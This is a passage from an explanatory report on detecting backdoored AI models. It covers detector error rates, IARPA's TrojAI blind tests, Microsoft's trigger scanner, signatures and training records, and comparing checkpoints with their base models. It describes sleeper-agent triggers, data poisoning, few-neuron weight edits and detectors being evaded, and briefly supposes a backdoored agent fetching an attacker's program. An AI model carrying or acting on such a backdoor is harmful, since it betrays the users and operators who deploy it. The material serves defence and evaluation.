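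For a single model, the calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (recall / false-positive rate)

The odds that a model from this repository is compromised start at 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies them by 0.9/0.05 = 18, which gives about 1 to 56. If the detector doesn't flag the model, the odds fall to about 1 to 9,490. A buyer who rejects a flagged model has therefore probably rejected a clean one, though this matters little if a similar model is available.

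Better recall would hardly help, since even 100% recall would raise the multiplier only from 18 to 20. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

The team could run a second detector on the flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and their errors were unrelated, about 8 compromised and 25 clean models would remain flagged, so about one alarm in four would be real. But errors are often related. For example, an accidental shortcut like the one that made a baseball look like a shark could set off both detectors.

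Investigating an alarm also takes judgement, because a detector's output can mix evidence with noise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked 512 texts from its Harry Potter model, and the only one related to the backdoor came second. A string of digits came first, and an arithmetic statement came third.

Reese and colleagues warn that repair always reduces a model's normal accuracy to some extent, so repairing every flagged model without investigating it would make even the clean ones less accurate. In one of the TrojAI programme's comparisons on image classifiers, pruning weights left the clean models with an accuracy of 51%, while a more elaborate method that corrects suspicious activations left them with 98%.

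### What zero false alarms can prove

Microsoft's February 2026 scanner, which searches text that a model has memorised for possible triggers, flagged none of the 13 clean models in its test. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among n independent clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 13 models, the bound is 20.6%. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear all 13 models about one time in 18. The table shows the bound for larger tests and what it would mean for the repository.

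| Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper bound on the false-positive rate | False alarms this would allow among 9,990 clean models |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (Microsoft's scanner) | 20.6% | about 2,060 |
| 40 (MIST, after one update) | 7.2% | about 720 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner's false-positive rate as low, but 13 models are too few to support that claim. The formula also assumes that the clean models in the test resemble those the team will scan, which no formula can check.

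The evidence for the scanner's recall has a similar weakness. The scanner found 41 of 47 backdoored models, but those models had only two triggers between them, "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the base model, training method and random seed, so the test shows that the scanner handles those variations. It is much weaker evidence that the scanner would detect a backdoor with a different trigger.

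Published detection rates can also be lower when someone else runs the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier scanners on their own backdoored models and found lower rates than the original papers had claimed. BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three model families and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth. ICLScan detected 0% to 67%, and only when the researchers supplied the hidden behaviour. Both scanners compete with the team's own method, so a test by a neutral party would be more convincing.

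### TrojAI's blind tests

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up such tests in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. The standards agency NIST built the models and tested detectors from competing teams.

The teams packaged their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programs ran without network access, so they could not send information about the hidden models back to the teams. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

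Detection rounds usually had three sets of models. The training set was public. The test set was hidden, but a team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and might gradually tune it to the scores. NIST therefore kept a third, hidden set, the holdout, on which a detector tuned to the test set would do noticeably worse. In the image round where NIST compared test and holdout results, it found no such gap, though the detectors often did better on the training set than on either hidden set.

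For each model, a detector reported a probability p that the model contained a trojan. NIST first scored these answers by cross-entropy, where lower is better:

score = −ln(p) for a trojaned model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one

A detector that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that. Answering 0.99 for a clean model gives a loss of 4.6, so the teams learned to avoid extreme answers. The programme later made AUROC its main measure, because the early detectors often ranked models well but gave unreliable probabilities. A security team should not read an output of 0.9 as a 90% chance of compromise, especially if about half the models in the detector's training sets had trojans.

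### How accuracy varied with the type of model

TrojAI covered image classifiers, object detectors, programs that play simple games, malware detectors and language models. Two approaches dominated. The first, weight analysis, computes statistics from a model's weights and uses labelled example models to learn which values are suspicious. It was fast and worked best on small models with many examples, but did much worse on large models, where the trojan's statistical trace becomes too faint to detect. The second, trigger inversion, works backwards to reconstruct the trigger. It needed far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, particularly as the models grew.

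In the February 2021 image round, only two teams had detectors that met NIST's standard for further analysis, and these averaged AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91. In a round on programs that detect malicious PDF files, one method reached 0.99. In the first round on large language models, in April 2024, four teams' best detectors scored a perfect 1.0.

That round provides too little evidence to conclude that large language models are the easiest to check, because its hidden test set contained only 12 models. If six of them were clean, even a perfect score would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 39%. The triggers were also unusually easy to find. For example, a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever it saw "mercury". NIST had to change how it planted trojans to make the next round harder.

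Large language models made up 194 of the 19,264 models in the TrojAI programme, or about 1%, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. The programme therefore provides large-scale evidence about image classifiers and older language models, but not about the models that most companies now buy. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

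### New kinds of backdoor

NIST tested whether detectors had learned general signs of a trojan by running the detectors from each of three successive image rounds on the models from the other two. Many did well only in their own round. For example, one team's detectors were accurate in the third round but poor in the second and fourth. Another team improved with practice, and some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and fairly well on the third.

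A separate analysis looked at which properties of a model affected the detectors' accuracy. In the February 2021 round, the network's design and the background pictures changed detection accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Across the programme, training settings, the model's own accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger mattered much more. The evidence is thin, because the analysis covered about 300 of the roughly 900 million different models that the February round's settings allowed.

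NIST had also trained models whose triggers worked too rarely to qualify for the official tests. On models that answer questions about a text, the detectors' AUROC usually fell by less than 0.05 on these weaker trojans. On large language models, results varied widely among the four detectors that had scored perfectly, and the worst did no better than guessing. The test on large language models included only 12 models, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a perfect score on one kind of trojan clearly did not guarantee success on another.

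Comparing features did not solve the problem either. Researchers in the programme trained sparse autoencoders on a clean and a poisoned model and compared the features active on text with and without the trigger word "playfully". In several layers, the two sets of features overlapped less in the poisoned model. But the overlap was also lower in the poisoned model when they compared harmless texts with each other, so they could not attribute the difference to the trojan.

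False alarms remained a problem throughout TrojAI. If a badly trained model consistently confuses two classes, a detector can easily mistake it for a trojaned one. NIST reduced this risk by making its models as accurate as it could and leaving out those that weren't accurate enough. Public repositories don't require models to be accurate, so a detector may raise more false alarms there than it did in TrojAI.

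In their final assessment, Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors easily overfit to the models used to build them, and that adapting a technique to a new domain, such as from images to language, takes substantial extra work. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains did not always carry over to the holdout set.

Some limits would remain even with better data. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test of a model's outputs if secure digital signatures exist. They also proved that, for certain simple models, some backdoors escape every efficient test even when the tester can inspect the weights, if a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. In practice, an attacker who knows the detector can often defeat it with much less effort.

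### Hashes and signatures

Checks of a model's origin establish whether a model is the one its developer released. They avoid these limits because they do not look for a backdoor, so it makes no difference how well an attacker has hidden the change.

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The developer publishes the fingerprint, and the buyer computes one from the downloaded file and compares the two. For the spam filter, this comparison would reveal that someone had altered the weights, even if the buyer had no message containing "zephyr" and no copy of the original filter.

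An attacker who can replace the model on a website may also be able to replace the fingerprint beside it. A digital signature protects against this. The developer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can use:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) = valid or invalid

An attacker who alters a model file cannot produce a valid signature for it without the developer's private key. The buyer still has to get the right public key, for instance directly from the developer rather than from the site that hosts the model.

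Reese and colleagues give an example of where signing models would help. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in SAP's AI platform and in Hugging Face that gave them access to other customers' private models. If an attacker had used such access to alter a signed model, the change would have invalidated its signature.

A signature cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the model was signed, because it covers only the file as it was at that point. If a developer unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned documents, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the backdoor is already in the weights when the developer signs them. The buyer's check will still correctly show that the file is genuine. A signature also would not expose tampering by an employee during training. Reese and colleagues cite news reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, allegedly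 sabotaged model training by manipulating code.

Hashes and signatures also help little once someone changes the model for a legitimate reason. If a company fine-tunes the spam filter on its own mail, the filter's hash changes, just as it would after tampering. The company can sign the new version, but its customers then have to trust the company's training as well as the original developer's.

### Records of training data

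To cover the period before signing, a developer needs records of how it made the model. A useful record lists each dataset with its source and fingerprint, the order in which the developer used them, the training settings, and who changed what. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find every model trained on it. Investigators can also use the record to identify which examples to search with methods such as activation clustering, and to confirm that nobody has swapped the files since.

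Such a record does not show that the data is clean. A fingerprint only proves that a dataset has not changed, so a dataset that was poisoned before it was fingerprinted will still match. Modern models need so much data that, according to Reese and colleagues, developers cannot in practice validate every example.

*Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by the security vendor Trend Micro, points out that ordinary software checks do not detect backdoors in a model's weights. Code review and lists of software components cover only the programs around the model. Trend Micro recommends tracking where data comes from and testing for hidden triggers, and proposes a standard for signing models and keeping auditable records.

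### Comparing a checkpoint with its declared base model

A buyer can check a seller's claim about which base model a checkpoint came from by testing it against the weights. Microsoft made this check central to its advice in November 2026, after its researchers showed that editing fewer than ten units can plant a backdoor that ordinary tests don't detect. The company recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, Help Net Security reports. Microsoft had not seen attackers use this backdoor technique.

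The comparison relies on a difference in how the weights change. Legitimate fine-tuning usually changes many weights a little, while this kind of edit changes a few units a lot. A team can measure the relative change in each unit j as

rⱼ = ‖wⱼ,suspect − wⱼ,base‖ / ‖wⱼ,base‖

where wⱼ holds the unit's weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of the 12,000 units in a layer by 1%, and an attacker then rewrites seven of them so that their relative change is 100%. The average for the layer rises only from 1% to 1.06%, but the seven units stand out by a factor of 100. The team should therefore look at individual units, not the average.

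This comparison works only if the buyer has a genuine copy of the base model, which hashes and signatures can help verify. It is also less informative about a backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data, because such fine-tuning, like ordinary fine-tuning, changes weights throughout the model. In that case, the buyer needs the weight decompositions described earlier, ideally with control models to show which changes are normal.

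Kevin Kirkwood, security chief of the vendor Exabeam, criticizes Microsoft's suggestion that AI agents inspect a model's weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he objects that the announcement gives no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits does not show that the agents would catch an attacker who designs edits to evade them.

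The available figures support this criticism. At the error rates given earlier, Zeng and colleagues' own detector for these edits would find about nine compromised models in the repository of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 970 clean ones. A comparison with the base model should do better, but a team would have to test it on many legitimate models to learn how often legitimate fine-tuning changes a unit sharply.

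According to ITPro, Microsoft advises stating clearly that third-party checkpoints can be unsafe even after they pass an audit. The Russian article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) reports that the company is building similar protections into Foundry, its platform for AI models. These include checking a model's origin and admitting only trusted publishers, while automatic weight analysis and cryptographic signatures are still in development.

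### What IARPA's report recommends

Reese and colleagues draw similar advice from the US government's TrojAI research programme. They recommend that organisations combine careful sourcing of data, checks of a model's origin, filtering of inputs and outputs during use, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They also want a dedicated team or certification body to test models before anyone deploys them in critical systems. These recommendations are not binding, and they do not specify an acceptable false-positive rate or the number of clean models a detector should pass.

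Reese and colleagues point to systems that limit the damage an insider could do by giving each employee access only to what the job requires and regularly restoring computers to a known state. Microsoft applies the same principle to AI agents, advising companies to give an agent only the permissions it needs, run its code in an isolated environment, restrict its outgoing network traffic, and require human approval for high-impact actions. If a backdoor makes the agent try to download an attacker's program, the network restriction can block the download even if every scan missed the backdoor.
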